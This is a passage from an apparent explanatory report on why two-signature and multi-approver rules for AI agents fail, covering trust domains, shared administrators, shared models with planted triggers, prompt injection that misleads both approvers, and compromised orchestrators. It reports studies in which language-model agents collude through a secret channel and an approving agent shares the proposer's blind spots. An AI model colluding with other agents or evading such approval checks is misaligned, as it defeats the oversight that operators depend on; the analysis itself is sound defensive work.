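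The next step is to list every route by which an action could happen. This includes the intended procedure, and also routes through maintenance, password recovery or software updates. For each route $w$, let $\text{Req}(w)$ be the set of trust domains whose cooperation it needs. A set of domains $X$ has execution authority, meaning that it can make the action happen without anyone else's consent, if it covers at least one route:

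$$\text{Req}(w) \subseteq X \quad \text{for some route } w.$$

A sufficient coalition is a set of domains whose cooperation is enough to authorise an action. It is minimal if no smaller set within it is also sufficient. Approvers in the same domain count as one, so a rule that requires three approvals may need the cooperation of just one domain.

Wu and colleagues apply this to an AI agent that transfers a specified sum to a named beneficiary. The action happens when the ledger records the transfer. They compare two arrangements that have the same four components and differ only in who controls those components.

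| Part of the system | Shared control | Independent boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that requests the transfer | Agent's domain | Agent's domain |
| Policy service that authorises it | Agent's domain | Agent's domain |
| Boundary that accepts or refuses the command | Agent's domain | Ledger's domain |
| Interface that records the transfer | Agent's domain | Ledger's domain |
| Updates and recovery for the boundary | Agent's domain | Ledger's domain |
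| Minimal sufficient coalition | Agent's domain alone | Both domains together |

Under shared control, whoever controls the agent's domain can request, authorise, accept and record the transfer, so the four components and their checks add no independent decision. If the ledger is in an independently controlled domain, whoever controls the agent's domain can still prepare and authorise a request but cannot make the ledger record it. Whoever controls the ledger's domain cannot make the transfer alone either, because they lack a valid request.

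The boundary is independent only if the agent's domain cannot change its rules, switch it off, go around it, or supply everything it needs to approve an action. The last condition is the easiest to overlook. The bank in the payments example may be a separate company with tamper-proof software, but if it pays automatically on two valid signatures, an attacker with both keys can make it pay every time. Wu and colleagues count an outside service as a participant only when it has a real choice to accept or refuse.

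They also consider a payment that needs approval from two out of three people. If one recovery service can reset all three people's credentials, whoever controls it can produce any two approvals. Requiring all three approvals would not help. The company would have to separate the recovery arrangements so that nobody acting alone could reset two approvers' credentials.

Exceptional routes can bypass a well-designed ordinary procedure. In another example, a device normally produces a digital signature only if one domain issues the command and another accepts it, but a third domain can install maintenance software that signs without this check. The minimal sufficient coalitions are therefore the first two domains together, or the maintenance domain alone. Wu and colleagues also found that in Havenlon's own protocol, the ordinary route needs five trust domains, while a route through certificate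 replacement needs only three.

A workable definition is that two approvers count as one for a particular action if a single trust domain can supply both approvals. Even approvers who count as two offer no protection if another domain can carry out the action without them. Applying the definition requires finding all the routes to the action and assigning each part to the right domain. Wu and colleagues present worked examples rather than tests of deployed systems, and they acknowledge that a hidden administrator or maintenance route would change the result.

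### Four ways to lose the same payment

Suppose the payments desk sends 48,000 euros to a criminal's account. If the controllers of agents A and B colluded, rotating the approvers, as NIST suggests, might have prevented it. If a single adversary controlled both agents, rotation would have helped only by bringing in an approver the adversary didn't control.

Alternatively, A and B may have made the same honest mistake. Perhaps both misread the supplier's notice or looked up the account number in the same inaccurate database. Putting the approvers in separate trust domains does not rule this out. Wu and colleagues say explicitly that their framework does not show resistance to collusion or to failures with a common cause.

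Misleading an agent and controlling it can be hard to tell apart. An agent deceived by a forged notice that would fool any careful reader makes an honest error, while a hidden instruction that makes the agent ignore the evidence and sign is closer to control. An attacker who can reliably obtain both signatures by either method is in effect the controller for that order.

Permissions that look harmless separately can also combine to allow a harmful action. Suppose agent A may update suppliers' bank details and agent B may pay any supplier on file. A receives a forged notice and changes a supplier's account number, and B then pays an invoice to that account. Neither agent has exceeded its permissions, and B has checked the payment against the record it was told to use. Li and colleagues' policy can prevent one user from holding both permissions, but only if someone has recognised that they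 belong to the same sensitive task. Even then, the policy does not stop one agent's output from misleading the other.

*Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) describes a system that governs how AI agents use data shared between organisations. The system judges each action separately, so it cannot detect a harmful plan made up of permitted steps. Lee and Lee list such plans as a threat that their design does not address, and they suspect it may be the most important threat on their list, because planning agents are designed to break goals into steps.

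### Four pairs of approvers

Two agents with one owner, as on the payments desk, share every failure that starts with the owner. The company can instruct both to sign anything, and so can a thief who takes over its main administrator account. But the company mainly worries about a mistaken or hijacked agent, not its own dishonesty. If B has its own key and checks the supplier's details in a source that A cannot alter, an email that hijacks A need not affect B. The pair can count as two approvers against a malicious email but only one against anyone who controls the administrator account. In AgentCity, where the other participants need protection from a dishonest owner, common ownership would defeat the purpose of the second signature.

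When two companies' agents use the same model, each company still has its own key, so neither can sign for the other, and a thief would need to steal both keys. But the agents share the model's weaknesses, so a misleading document that fools one may well fool the other, especially if their instructions are similar. If both companies use the developer's hosted service, the developer, or an intruder in its systems, could change the model's behaviour for both and might obtain both approvals. If each company runs its own downloaded copy, the developer cannot change those copies later, but both would still contain any flaw or hidden behaviour already in the model.

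Separate ownership can also fail to keep approvers independent when one organisation's agent reads text from another. In Lee and Lee's system, the data provider's agent drafts the policy that will bind the consumer's agents. Lee and Lee treat the drafting agent and the agents it regulates as one party, because the consumer could plant an instruction in the data that the drafting agent reads. This is a deliberately pessimistic assumption about what an attacker could do, not a finding about how often it happens. It is sensible for an approver that must read material from the party it is checking.

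Suppose two different models run under one orchestrator, the software that passes work between them, and the orchestrator holds both signing keys. The models may be prone to different errors, so the second may catch an unintentional mistake by the first. But anyone who takes over the orchestrator can sign without consulting either model, or ask the approving model for a verdict and ignore its refusal. The two approvers therefore count as one against that attacker, even if the models come from rival companies. Moving the approver's key to a separately administered service would help only if that service received the verdict directly from the approving model, because a compromised orchestrator could report a refusal as an approval.

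Two people who rely on one screen can both be deceived by it. Each has a key and can refuse to sign, so bribing or threatening one of them is not enough, and one person's lapse in attention need not affect the other. But if the payment software shows the supplier's old account number while the order contains the criminal's, both may sign in good faith. Lee and Lee list a similar attack, in which a reviewer sees different text from what the computer reads. Tying the approval to a hash of the order does not solve this, because the hash fixes what the people sign but doesn't affect what the screen shows.

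These two people count as one if the screen is their only source of information, because whoever controls it can probably obtain both signatures. If one of them phones the supplier on a known number, or reads the order on a separately administered device, the attacker must also deceive that person another way. Either precaution would help more than adding a third approver who uses the same screen.

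## Why two valid signatures do not stop one adversary

Suppose one adversary controls both agents on the payments desk. It might have taken over the orchestrator or the administrator account, or hijacked each agent separately by prompt injection. The two-signature rule then stops no correctly filled-in order, even when it works as designed, and stronger cryptography would not help.

### The argument step by step

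1. The bank checks only that an order is well formed and that both signatures on it are valid.
2. Whoever controls an agent's identity can make it sign any well-formed order.
3. An adversary who controls both identities can therefore put two valid signatures on any well-formed order.
4. So the bank's check rejects none of the well-formed orders that this adversary might want to send.
5. Only a test of the order's content can still stop a harmful one.

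We can also put this in terms of sets. Let $F$ be the set of well-formed orders, and let $S_A$ and $S_B$ be the orders that agents A and B will sign. The bank pays the orders in

$$F \cap S_A \cap S_B.$$

If an adversary takes over A, $S_A$ includes all of $F$, and the bank pays whatever is in $F \cap S_B$, so agent B's judgement still matters. If the adversary also takes over B, the bank pays anything in $F$.

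In Step 2, an adversary who controls A and B has them sign the harmful order, so it doesn't need to forge a signature. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026), a security design for robots directed by a language model, uses the standard definition of unforgeability. An attacker may ask the signer to sign any messages it likes, and succeeds only by producing a valid signature on a message that the signer never signed. The signatures on the harmful order are not forgeries under this definition, because A and B did sign it.

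Step 2 overstates the power of an attacker who can only influence the agents. When Chepuri and Srivastava planted instructions in the material given to two language models, the models followed them in 109 of 240 trials. If A and B were each misled that often, and independently, an attacker would get both signatures on about one order in five. This estimate is rough, because the models in the test were planning robots' errands rather than approving payments, but an attacker who can keep trying doesn't need a high success rate.

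Step 1 is true of the bank but not of every checker. In AuthGuard-R, a separate program compares each action with a mission that a human operator signed beforehand. If the mission is to deliver a package to Room 101 and a fake notice causes the robot to try to go to Room 103, the program blocks the action because the destinations differ. It blocked all 109 unauthorised actions in the trials. This test of content works because the attacker could not alter the signed mission. An attacker who also had the operator's key could have signed a mission to Room 103.

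### The 48,000 euros again

The adversary writes an order with the supplier's name, the genuine invoice number, the correct amount and a criminal's account number. The account number has the right length and valid check digits. Agents A and B both sign the order. The bank computes $V(pk_A, m, s_A)$ and $V(pk_B, m, s_B)$, gets 1 both times, and pays.

The order passed every check the bank ran, just as an honest order would have. Longer keys, a newer signature algorithm or tamper-proof key storage would make forgery harder, but this attack involves no forgery.

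The bank could stop this order by checking the account number against a list the company had confirmed by telephone. This check would make $F$ smaller, because the adversary could then pay only genuine suppliers. It might still pay one of them ten times too much, perhaps by arrangement with that supplier. A limit on the amount would shrink $F$ further. The two signatures would still add no protection against this adversary within what remains of $F$.

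*ChainIT Transaction Truth* (2026), a design for controlling digital currency payments, warns against treating approval and signing as the same thing. A company may require two officers to approve a transfer while its digital wallet requires signatures from several machines. The officers may hold no part of the wallet's key, and the machines' operators may have no authority to approve payments. The design requires both the approvals and the signatures, so an attacker with the wallet's keys still lacks the officers' approval. It also requires a new decision before an AI agent can pay a new beneficiary or a changed destination, as on the payments desk. That decision helps only if the adversary does not control whoever makes it.

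### When one approver is still honest

The rule is much more useful when the adversary has captured only agent A. The adversary cannot forge B's signature, so it has to write an order that B will accept. If B looks up the supplier's account in a source that A cannot change, B will probably notice that the criminal's account number does not match. The company also learns from B's refusal that something is wrong with A.

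How well this works depends on how many attempts the adversary gets. Suppose, for illustration, that B misses one bad order in a hundred, at random. A single bad order then has a 1% chance of getting through, but the chance that at least one of a hundred gets through is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

The company therefore needs to suspend A after a few refusals, or B's occasional lapses will eventually let the adversary succeed.

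Honest mistakes are easier to deal with, because an agent that misreads a digit isn't trying to get past B. If B's lapses are independent of A's, B is worthwhile even if it catches only 80% of A's errors.

### The guarantee for fewer than t signers

A threshold signature is a more general version of the two-key arrangement. It divides the power to sign among $n$ parties, any $t$ of whom can produce a valid signature together. In Chepuri and Srivastava's design, a robot's routine actions need one approval and riskier ones need two. The most dangerous, such as disabling a safety interlock, can require a threshold signature from $t$ of $n$ authorities.

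Under their Theorem IX.7, if an adversary has compromised fewer than $t$ of the signing authorities, the probability that an unauthorised high-risk action passes the approval check is negligible. "Negligible" is a technical term meaning that as the security parameter (roughly, the length of the keys) grows, the probability eventually falls below $1/p$ for every positive polynomial $p$ in that parameter.

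A valid approval is a threshold signature on a hash of the mission's identifier, the action, a summary of the robot's state, an expiry time and a counter. The proof considers an adversary who tries to forge a new approval or reuse an old one. With fewer than $t$ shares of the key, the adversary can forge an approval only by breaking the signature scheme. Reusing an old approval fails because the hash ties it to a particular action and state, and the counter and expiry time show that it is old.

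For a two-signature rule, $t = 2$, so the guarantee covers an adversary with one key. That adversary has practically no chance of passing the signature check, but a second key makes it certain to pass.

Chepuri and Srivastava acknowledge that the proof assumes independent, securely stored approval keys, and that a malicious operator with proper authority can still sign a harmful mission. In Wu and colleagues' terms, one should count the trust domains behind the shares rather than the shares.

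### What AgentCity concedes

Ruan and Zhang (2026) acknowledge this limit of their two-signature rule in *AgentCity*. In NP-6, the non-guarantee mentioned earlier, they write that the rule "provides no resistance" when one adversary controls both the Legislative and Regulatory Agents. They call this collusion, although the case they describe involves only one adversary.

The adversary can complete the whole session with all seven types of message well formed and validly signed, and still finish with a malicious contract. NP-6 names three kinds of harmful content that the contract could include:

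- **Adversarial wiring.** The wiring determines which program passes its results to which. In AgentCity's example of classifying web pages, the adversary could route the pages through a program that alters them before anyone classifies them.
- **False penalty parameters.** In AgentCity's template for a specification, a producer deposits 1,000 units and loses 500 if its software does not match the registered hash. An adversary could reduce that penalty to 5, so that swapping the software costs almost nothing.
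- **Malicious task assignments.** The adversary could assign the work to software that it wrote itself. If the software is properly registered, its hash will match.

AgentCity's automated audit should catch some manipulations of the contract code. Ruan and Zhang leave the rest to human adjudicators, who would have to spot the problem in the session's record before work begins, but they do not guarantee that the adjudicators will be competent or act in good faith. They say the design has no structural defence left if the adversary controls both signers and also corrupts the adjudicators.

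NP-6 says that "multi-party legislative consensus" will address the problem in future work, and refers to a later appendix. That appendix lists four items of future work, but multi-party consensus isn't one of them.

### How much harder it is to capture two roles

An adversary has to capture both roles, which is harder than capturing one, and this is a good reason to require both signatures. How much harder depends on how often a single event captures both roles.

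Let $p$ be the chance that an adversary compromises a given role during some period, say a year. Let $b$ be the share of those compromises that come from a common cause, such as a stolen administrator password, which captures both roles at once. The common cause then occurs with probability $bp$. Each role also has a probability $(1-b)p$ of falling separately. Ignoring the small chance that both happen in the same period, we get

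$$P(\text{both}) = bp + ((1-b)p)^2.$$

Reliability engineers use the same idea, called a beta-factor model, to estimate how often backup equipment fails along with the equipment it is meant to replace. The table uses $p = 0.02$. Its values are illustrative, not measured.

| Share of compromises with a common cause, $b$ | Chance of losing both roles | Improvement over a single role |
|---:|---:|---:|
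| 0 | 0.0004 | 50 times |
| 0.01 | 0.0006 | 34 times |
| 0.1 | 0.0023 | 9 times |
| 0.5 | 0.0101 | 2 times |
| 1 | 0.0200 | None |

A second, fully independent role makes a successful attack fifty times less likely, but most of that benefit disappears if only a tenth of compromises have a common cause. The common-cause term becomes the larger of the two once $b$ exceeds about 2%, so a designer who wants the full benefit has to make common causes very rare.

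Ruan and Zhang make a related calculation for AgentCity's redundant checkers, which do the same task separately and compare results. Their design estimate of the chance of detecting misconduct is 80.5% if the checkers' errors are independent, but only 48.0% if the errors are perfectly correlated. They expect language models that judge the same work to make somewhat correlated errors, especially if the checkers all use the same model.

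The formula treats compromises as random events, which suits accidents and opportunistic attacks. An attacker who knows that both signatures are necessary will look for a single way to compromise both agents, since stealing one administrator account may be easier than deceiving two agents separately. Against that attacker, the right value of $b$ could be much higher than past incidents suggest.

### Adding more signers

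If two approvers are not enough, a company might add a third. Assuming that the common cause captures all three, the calculation becomes

$$bp + ((1-b)p)^3 = 0.002 + 0.000006 \approx 0.0020,$$

compared with 0.0023 for two. Further signers would help even less, because the total can never fall below $bp$, which is 0.002. Halving the share of common causes to 0.05 would bring the figure for two signers down to about 0.0014, which is better than any number of extra signers could achieve.

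Adding signers can increase the risk of compromise if the number of required signatures stays the same. Companies often prefer two-out-of-three schemes because one approver can then be absent, but these schemes also let the adversary choose which two approvers to compromise. If each approver is compromised independently with probability $p = 0.02$, the chance that at least two of three are compromised is about 0.0012, three times the chance that both are compromised in a two-signer scheme.

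Multi-party consensus, the remedy that AgentCity promises, is a more elaborate way of adding approvers. Ruan and Zhang mean a Byzantine fault-tolerant protocol, which lets a group reach a common decision even if some members lie or send different messages to different members. Such protocols typically work if fewer than a third of the members are faulty. They prevent a dishonest minority from imposing its choice or splitting the group, but a dishonest majority can still agree on a harmful contract. Ruan and Zhang claim only that consensus "raises the number of roles an adversary must compromise".

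For jobs that involve several organisations, AgentCity already has an option to use several Regulatory Agents. With five of them, the default formula requires four approvals, so an adversary would need to control four Regulatory Agents and the Legislative Agent, which is five roles instead of two. That is a substantial obstacle if five separate companies run the Regulatory Agents on different models. If all five use the same model provider, a compromise there could give the adversary control of all of them. The human adjudicators can also change the number of approvals required. AgentCity's table of settings permits as few as one and gives a default of two, which conflicts with the formula.

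Ruan and Zhang also suggest having several Codification Agents independently translate the specification into code, and deploying the code only if, say, two out of three produce the same result. This would protect against a dishonest translator, but not against NP-6, where the specification is already malicious and honest translators would all turn it into the same harmful contract.

### Accomplices can betray each other

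Unlike an adversary who controls both approvers, a conspirator depends on an accomplice who may refuse or inform. Economists have studied how a two-approval rule can exploit this dependence.

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, an influential 1986 paper by the economist Jean Tirole, models an owner who employs a worker and a supervisor. The supervisor sometimes finds proof that the worker is more productive than the owner thinks, and can show or hide this proof but not fake it. The worker wants it hidden and can pay the supervisor to keep quiet. Tirole showed that the owner can get the best achievable result with contracts that make this bribe unprofitable, by paying the supervisor at least as much for the proof as the worker would pay to suppress it.

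In a bank, a maker who could steal 48,000 euros might offer the checker almost all of it, so the reward for reporting the attempt would have to be about as large. But if one adversary controls both the maker and the checker, the reward cannot turn one against the other. The adversary might even make money by having the maker propose a theft and the checker report it for the reward.

AgentCity relies on a similar incentive for its human adjudicators, who put up deposits they can lose. Ruan and Zhang calculate that bribing enough of them would cost 67% to 80% of a job's value, and conclude that bribery would be irrational. But someone who could steal the job's whole value would still make a profit, so the conclusion holds only if the briber could extract less than the bribes cost.

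Corrupt deals are also fragile because nobody can go to court over a broken promise to return a favour. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested whether a second official makes such deals less likely to succeed. In the experiment, 192 participants at the University of Munich played for money.

In each round, a briber could offer an official up to 12 units, and the experimenter tripled the offer. An official who accepted could then either do nothing or do the briber a favour worth 16 units, which cost the official 4 and the public 24. A purely selfish official would take the money and do nothing, so a selfish briber should offer nothing.

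In some groups, two officials had to decide together. They voted separately, and if they disagreed, they saw each other's votes and voted again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they never agreed, the deal failed, so either official could veto it. The same participants stayed together for ten rounds.

A single official completed the corrupt deal 25% of the time. If two officials had each decided independently with that probability, the rate would have been about 6%. Instead, pairs completed the deal 47% of the time when each official received as much as a single official would have, and 42% when they split the bribe. The average bribe in the 47% group was not significantly larger than with one official, so bigger bribes do not explain the difference. Schikora concludes that the pairs were better at pursuing long-term profit by returning the favour, which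 kept the bribes coming.

This is good evidence that two approvers who can talk to each other do not decide independently. It is weaker evidence about real offices, because nobody in the experiment could report a colleague and no outside auditor was looking for corruption. In some of the failed deals, the official took the bribe and cheated the briber, so a low success rate does not necessarily mean that officials were honest.

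Other experiments have had mixed results. Horten, in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle*, counts two in which adding a second decision-maker increased corruption and one in which it reduced corruption. The one that found a reduction, *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019), added the second person on the briber's side. The addition made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated.

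People also lie together readily when both profit. In an experiment Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi published in 2015, one person rolled a die in private and reported the number, then a partner who had seen the report rolled privately and reported a number too. Both earned money if the reported numbers matched. Honest pairs would match about 17% of the time, but the participants reported matches about 80% of the time.

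To collude, separately controlled AI agents also need to reach an agreement. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) gave two agents a secret channel in a bluffing game called Liar's Bar. Over 31 games they sent each other 1,869 messages, 73.7% of which contained a promise not to challenge the other's plays. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) includes explicit or implicit communication in its definition of collusion.

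*Sticky Collusion* (2026) describes tests that try to break up such a partnership by stopping the colluders' rewards or replacing one colluder with a new agent that has no memory of earlier rounds. In a pilot test, an auditor asks one agent whether its partner followed the rules, and the partner loses 10 points if the agent answers "no". Each of these measures acts on the relationship between two parties.

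Two conspirators must each prefer their share of the money to the reward for informing on the other. A single controller of both A and B only has to prefer the whole sum to the expected penalty, because it has no partner to make promises to or split the proceeds with. It can also instruct A and B separately, so the only message between them may be the payment order that A would have sent anyway.

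The adversary may still have to fear betrayal in two cases. If the adversary is a gang rather than one person, a member may inform on the others, perhaps for a reward. If the adversary does not fully control both roles, one of the agents may notice something wrong and alert the company. Step 2 of the argument fails in this second case because it assumes full control.

### When the fear of blame is a deterrent

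Even if two signatures do not stop a theft, investigators can use them to see which keys approved it. People who expect to be traced this way may decide not to sign. In *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws*, Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with 2,506 participants in nine nations, which found substantially less bribery when a monitor was present. They attribute the reduction to participants' belief that the monitor would expose them.

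For this to work on someone who controls AI agents, the expected penalty has to exceed the gain. Ruan and Zhang write the condition as

$$P_{\text{eff}} \times s_{\min} \times r > \delta V_m,$$

where $P_{\text{eff}}$ is the probability of detection, $s_{\min}$ is the agent's deposit, $r$ is the fraction of the deposit that it would lose, $V_m$ is the value of the job and $\delta$ is the share of that value that the adversary could take. If a thief could take 48,000 euros, had a 50% chance of detection and would lose the whole deposit, the deposit would need to be more than 96,000 euros. By their own estimate, a high-risk task in a job worth $100,000 would require a deposit of about $376,000. They acknowledge that few participants could afford this.

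The condition is designed for the producers who do the work. AgentCity's main text says that agents in its administrative roles, including the two signers, cannot hold stakes. An appendix does require every agent to pay a registration deposit, 1,000 units by default, but that would hardly discourage someone who could gain much more by controlling both signers. Ruan and Zhang also recognise that an owner willing to lose money can keep misbehaving until caught.

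Blame is most likely to deter an employee or a registered owner whom the victim can identify and make pay, and who has more to lose than to gain. It does little to deter a thief abroad who has stolen both keys or hijacked both agents, because investigators who trace the signatures will end up back at the company that lost the money.

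## How one adversary comes to control both roles

The protection a second signature adds depends mostly on how often a single event compromises both signers. For AI agents, that event could be the theft of an administrator's account, a fault in a model that both agents use, or a misleading document that both read. An adversary can also compromise only one agent and use it to steer the other, or invent the second party. There are remedies for all of these, but each relies on the adversary not controlling something else.

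### One administrator behind two keys

The simplest way to control two agents is to control whoever administers them both. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* uses the term "singular governance" for a system in which one organisation governs every agent and can act on all of them without anyone else's agreement. This lets the organisation shut down all the agents when they misbehave, but an intruder who gains the same powers can replace both agents' instructions or keys.

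In 2022, an intruder stole cryptocurrency worth about $600 million from Ronin, a blockchain built for the game Axie Infinity. Moving funds out of Ronin required signatures from five of its nine validators, the computers that approve transactions. Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of them. By its own account, it had also been given permission to sign for a fifth, which belonged to a separate organisation, and nobody withdrew that permission when the arrangement ended. The intruder was therefore able to get all five signatures by breaking into Sky Mavis's systems. The validators were ordinary servers rather than AI agents, but the same mistake would defeat a rule that requires several agents to approve an action.

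AgentCity also puts both signers under one authority. The Legislative and Regulatory Agents exist from the start and hold fixed roles, and a panel of human adjudicators can change their permissions or remove them. Ruan and Zhang want at least five adjudicators and recommend seven. But in their outline of the contract code, the function that registers a signer checks only that the request comes from an authorised adjudicator's address. The designers may intend this to be a shared address that needs the whole panel's approval. If it isn't, one adjudicator, or anyone who stole that adjudicator's key, could install both signers.

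The direct remedy is to put the two signers in separate trust domains, including for updates and key recovery. This is somewhat less convenient, since no single administrator can then repair both agents in an emergency. The company also has to keep the domains separate. Ronin's fifth validator belonged to another organisation, but one forgotten permission undid that separation.

Rotation and random assignment work differently. They don't prevent a takeover, but they leave the adversary unsure which approver it needs. Suppose a company has 20 agents that can approve payments and picks one at random for each order. An adversary that controls the proposer and three of the approvers has a 15% chance of drawing an approver it controls. But if it can withdraw a refused order and submit it again with a fresh draw, its chance of succeeding within ten attempts is

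$$1 - 0.85^{10} \approx 80\%.$$

A refused order should therefore stay with the approver that refused it, or go to a human. Random assignment also fails if the adversary has captured the program making the draw or an administrator account that covers all 20 approvers, because either would give it an approver it controls on the first draw.

AgentCity rotates its adjudicators but not its two signers. No adjudicator may be the sole approver of more than two decisions of the same type in a row, and none may rule on a case involving an agent linked to their own address. The second rule compares addresses, so an adjudicator who secretly owns an agent through another address could still rule on that agent's case. Ruan and Zhang leave electing the signers to future work.

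### One model in both roles

Two agents with separate keys and administrators may still run on the same model. Ruan and Zhang assume that the companies supplying AgentCity's models are honest, meaning nobody has trained a model to give biased answers when it encounters a trigger an attacker chose. If that assumption is false, whoever planted the trigger could influence every agent running the model, including both signers, without stealing a key.

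Ruan and Zhang's remedy is to use models from several providers. They estimate that if one of three providers were compromised, the system would lose about a third of the diversity among its evaluators. That may be tolerable for a large group of evaluators, but the two-signature rule depends on one particular pair. AgentCity's registration conditions do not require the two signers to use different providers. If each signer's provider were chosen at random from three, both would have the same one a third of the time. Adding a condition that their providers differ would prevent this. Ruan and Zhang's current experiment does not directly test a compromised provider, which they leave to a later paper. They also note that ruling out a compromised provider would take cryptographic evidence of where a model's weights came from, which no major provider offers.

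A shared model can weaken the second approval even when its provider is honest, because both agents tend to miss the same problems. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's offices run by Claudius, an agent that used Anthropic's Claude models. In the first phase, Claudius lost money, partly because staff could talk it into discounts. In the second, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs added another agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Cash set sales targets and announced that all financial decisions needed its approval.

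The number of discounts then fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but granted about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which cost the shop the entire sale. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have begun to make money in spite of Cash. It said that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots, as one would expect of two agents with the same underlying model.

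In one case, an employee asked Claudius to agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Claudius and Cash were both ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The approver had the same gap in its knowledge as the proposer, so reading the proposal more carefully would not have helped.

Project Vend provides only suggestive evidence. Some of the requests may have deserved approval, and Anthropic was changing Claudius's tools, instructions and model during this period. Anthropic did not try a chief executive based on another company's model. It suspects that many of the agents' bad decisions came from their training to be helpful, and other companies train their models to be helpful too.

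Broader evidence suggests that changing provider helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models with the same provider or architecture made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across different providers and architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes became more similar as their capabilities increased, and that models used as judges favoured models similar to themselves.

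Both studies tested models that newer ones have since overtaken, so the exact figures may have changed. The 60% figure measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, but a company with two approvers needs to know how often B is wrong when A is.

### A panel of different models

Engineers of safety-critical software faced this problem long before language models. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 programmers or teams each independently wrote a program to the same specification. In a million tests, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent.

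*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) cites that result and proposes a system meant to work around it. AI agents propose changes to cloud systems, such as deleting old backups or opening a firewall, and a panel of other agents, called validators, votes on whether each change is safe. Low-risk changes go to two validators, medium-risk ones to four and high-risk ones to seven. The validators use different models and specialist instructions, so one might review a change as a security auditor and another as a database administrator. Some specialists can veto a change. A separate program, the gate, carries out a change only if it has the required signed votes.

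He and Yu tested this on 120 unsafe and 250 safe changes, with five runs of each.

| Who reviews the change | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---:|---:|
| A program with fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The agent that proposed it | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| A panel using one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| The panel with generic instructions | 14.8% | 15.1% |
| The panel without diversity | 6.9% | 4.0% |
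| The full mixed panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The panel using one model did no better than a single agent reviewing its own proposal; it did slightly worse, but the confidence intervals overlap. The full mixed panel approved about two unsafe changes in 600 trials. For high-risk changes, which needed seven validators, the median check took 4.12 seconds and the average cost was 8 cents.

The comparison probably overstates the benefit of mixing models. The one-model panel used only a compact, fast model, while the mixed panel also had access to two leading general-purpose models, so some of the improvement may have come from better models. A panel of only one of the stronger models would have been a fairer test. The specialist instructions also mattered, since replacing them with generic ones raised unsafe approvals from 0.3% to 14.8%.

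He and Yu define diversity by how far validators' mistakes coincide. Let $F_i$ be 1 when validator $i$ judges a change wrongly and 0 otherwise. The correlation between two validators is

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\text{Cov}(F_i, F_j)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(F_i)\,\text{Var}(F_j)}}.$$

The system sets a limit on this correlation for every pair on a panel, and the limit is stricter for riskier changes. If two approvers each let through a share $p$ of unsafe changes, and their correlation on those changes is $\rho$, the chance that both let one through is

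$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

Suppose $p$ is 18.5%, the rate for the single agent in the table. Two independent approvers would then both miss 3.4% of unsafe changes. With a correlation of 0.5 they would miss 11.0%, and with a correlation of 1 they would miss 18.5%, so the second approver would add nothing.

He and Yu say they estimated the correlations from a separate set of 100 changes, but they do not publish the values. Ten of those changes were ambiguous, and the other 90 covered three kinds of work, with about 30 changes for each. A validator that was wrong 10% of the time would make only about three mistakes in a single pass through each group, which is too few to tell how closely its mistakes match another validator's. When the system lacks good data on two validators with the same model, it assumes their correlation is high. So although He and Yu measured how well a mixed panel performed,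 the independence of its members is closer to an assumption.

In their simulations, the mixed panel approved 0.1% of unsafe changes at a correlation of zero, 0.8% at 0.5 and 8.4% at 1. Its 0.3% rate in the main test has a 95% confidence interval from 0% to 0.8%, so it is compatible with any correlation from zero to about 0.5. The panel using one model approved 21.0% in the main test, the same as its simulated rate when all its members fail together.

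These results concern honest mistakes on invented scenarios, some modelled on public incidents. An attacker would instead look for a weakness that several models share. He and Yu acknowledge that correlations between pairs can miss failures that occur only when three or more validators err together, and that a provider's update can make old estimates obsolete.

A mixed panel can also have a single administrator. In He and Yu's design, one control system supplies the information that validators read and relays all their requests to the models. He and Yu assume this system is trustworthy. Anyone who took it over could influence all seven validators, whatever models those validators used.

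The choice of panel is predictable too. The gate repeats the selection to check that nobody has substituted a friendlier panel, so the selection has to give the same result each time. Anyone with the proposal, the state of the system and the list of validators could therefore work out the panel in advance, which removes the uncertainty that makes rotation useful against bribery. The designers could avoid this by adding a random number, drawn only after the agent submits its proposal and then published for the gate to check.

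### One document that misleads both agents

Agents with different models and administrators may still read the same email from a supplier. If that email contains a prompt injection, the attacker could influence both agents with one message.

He and Yu recognise that an instruction hidden in a proposal or its supporting evidence could reach the whole panel, because validators have to read the proposal to judge it. Their system marks proposals and evidence as data rather than instructions, which they say reduces the risk without eliminating it. They also expect that text written to fool one model is less likely to fool the others. This is plausible, but their benchmark doesn't test it, as none of its scenario types involves hidden instructions.

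A more promising remedy is to give the approver evidence that did not come through the proposer. He and Yu describe an agent that needs to free disk space and finds a folder of backups named "active". It takes the name to mean that the backups are still being made, and decides to delete them, but they are the only copies from which the company could restore its database. The agent's own account would repeat the misreading. He and Yu's design also gives each validator a description of the system that the agent did not write, from which the validator could learn that no other usable backup exists.

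This works only if the two sets of evidence have different origins. The separately collected information may include system logs, where He and Yu say an attacker might plant instructions. The proposer and the validators would then read the same planted text, even though they obtained it separately. On the payments desk, agent B gains little by looking up the account number in the supplier database if an employee has just updated the database from the same forged email.

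He and Yu did not test the panel without the extra information, so their results do not show how much it contributed. This would be worth testing, because collecting separate evidence may help an approver more than changing its model.

### When the approver sees only the proposer's case

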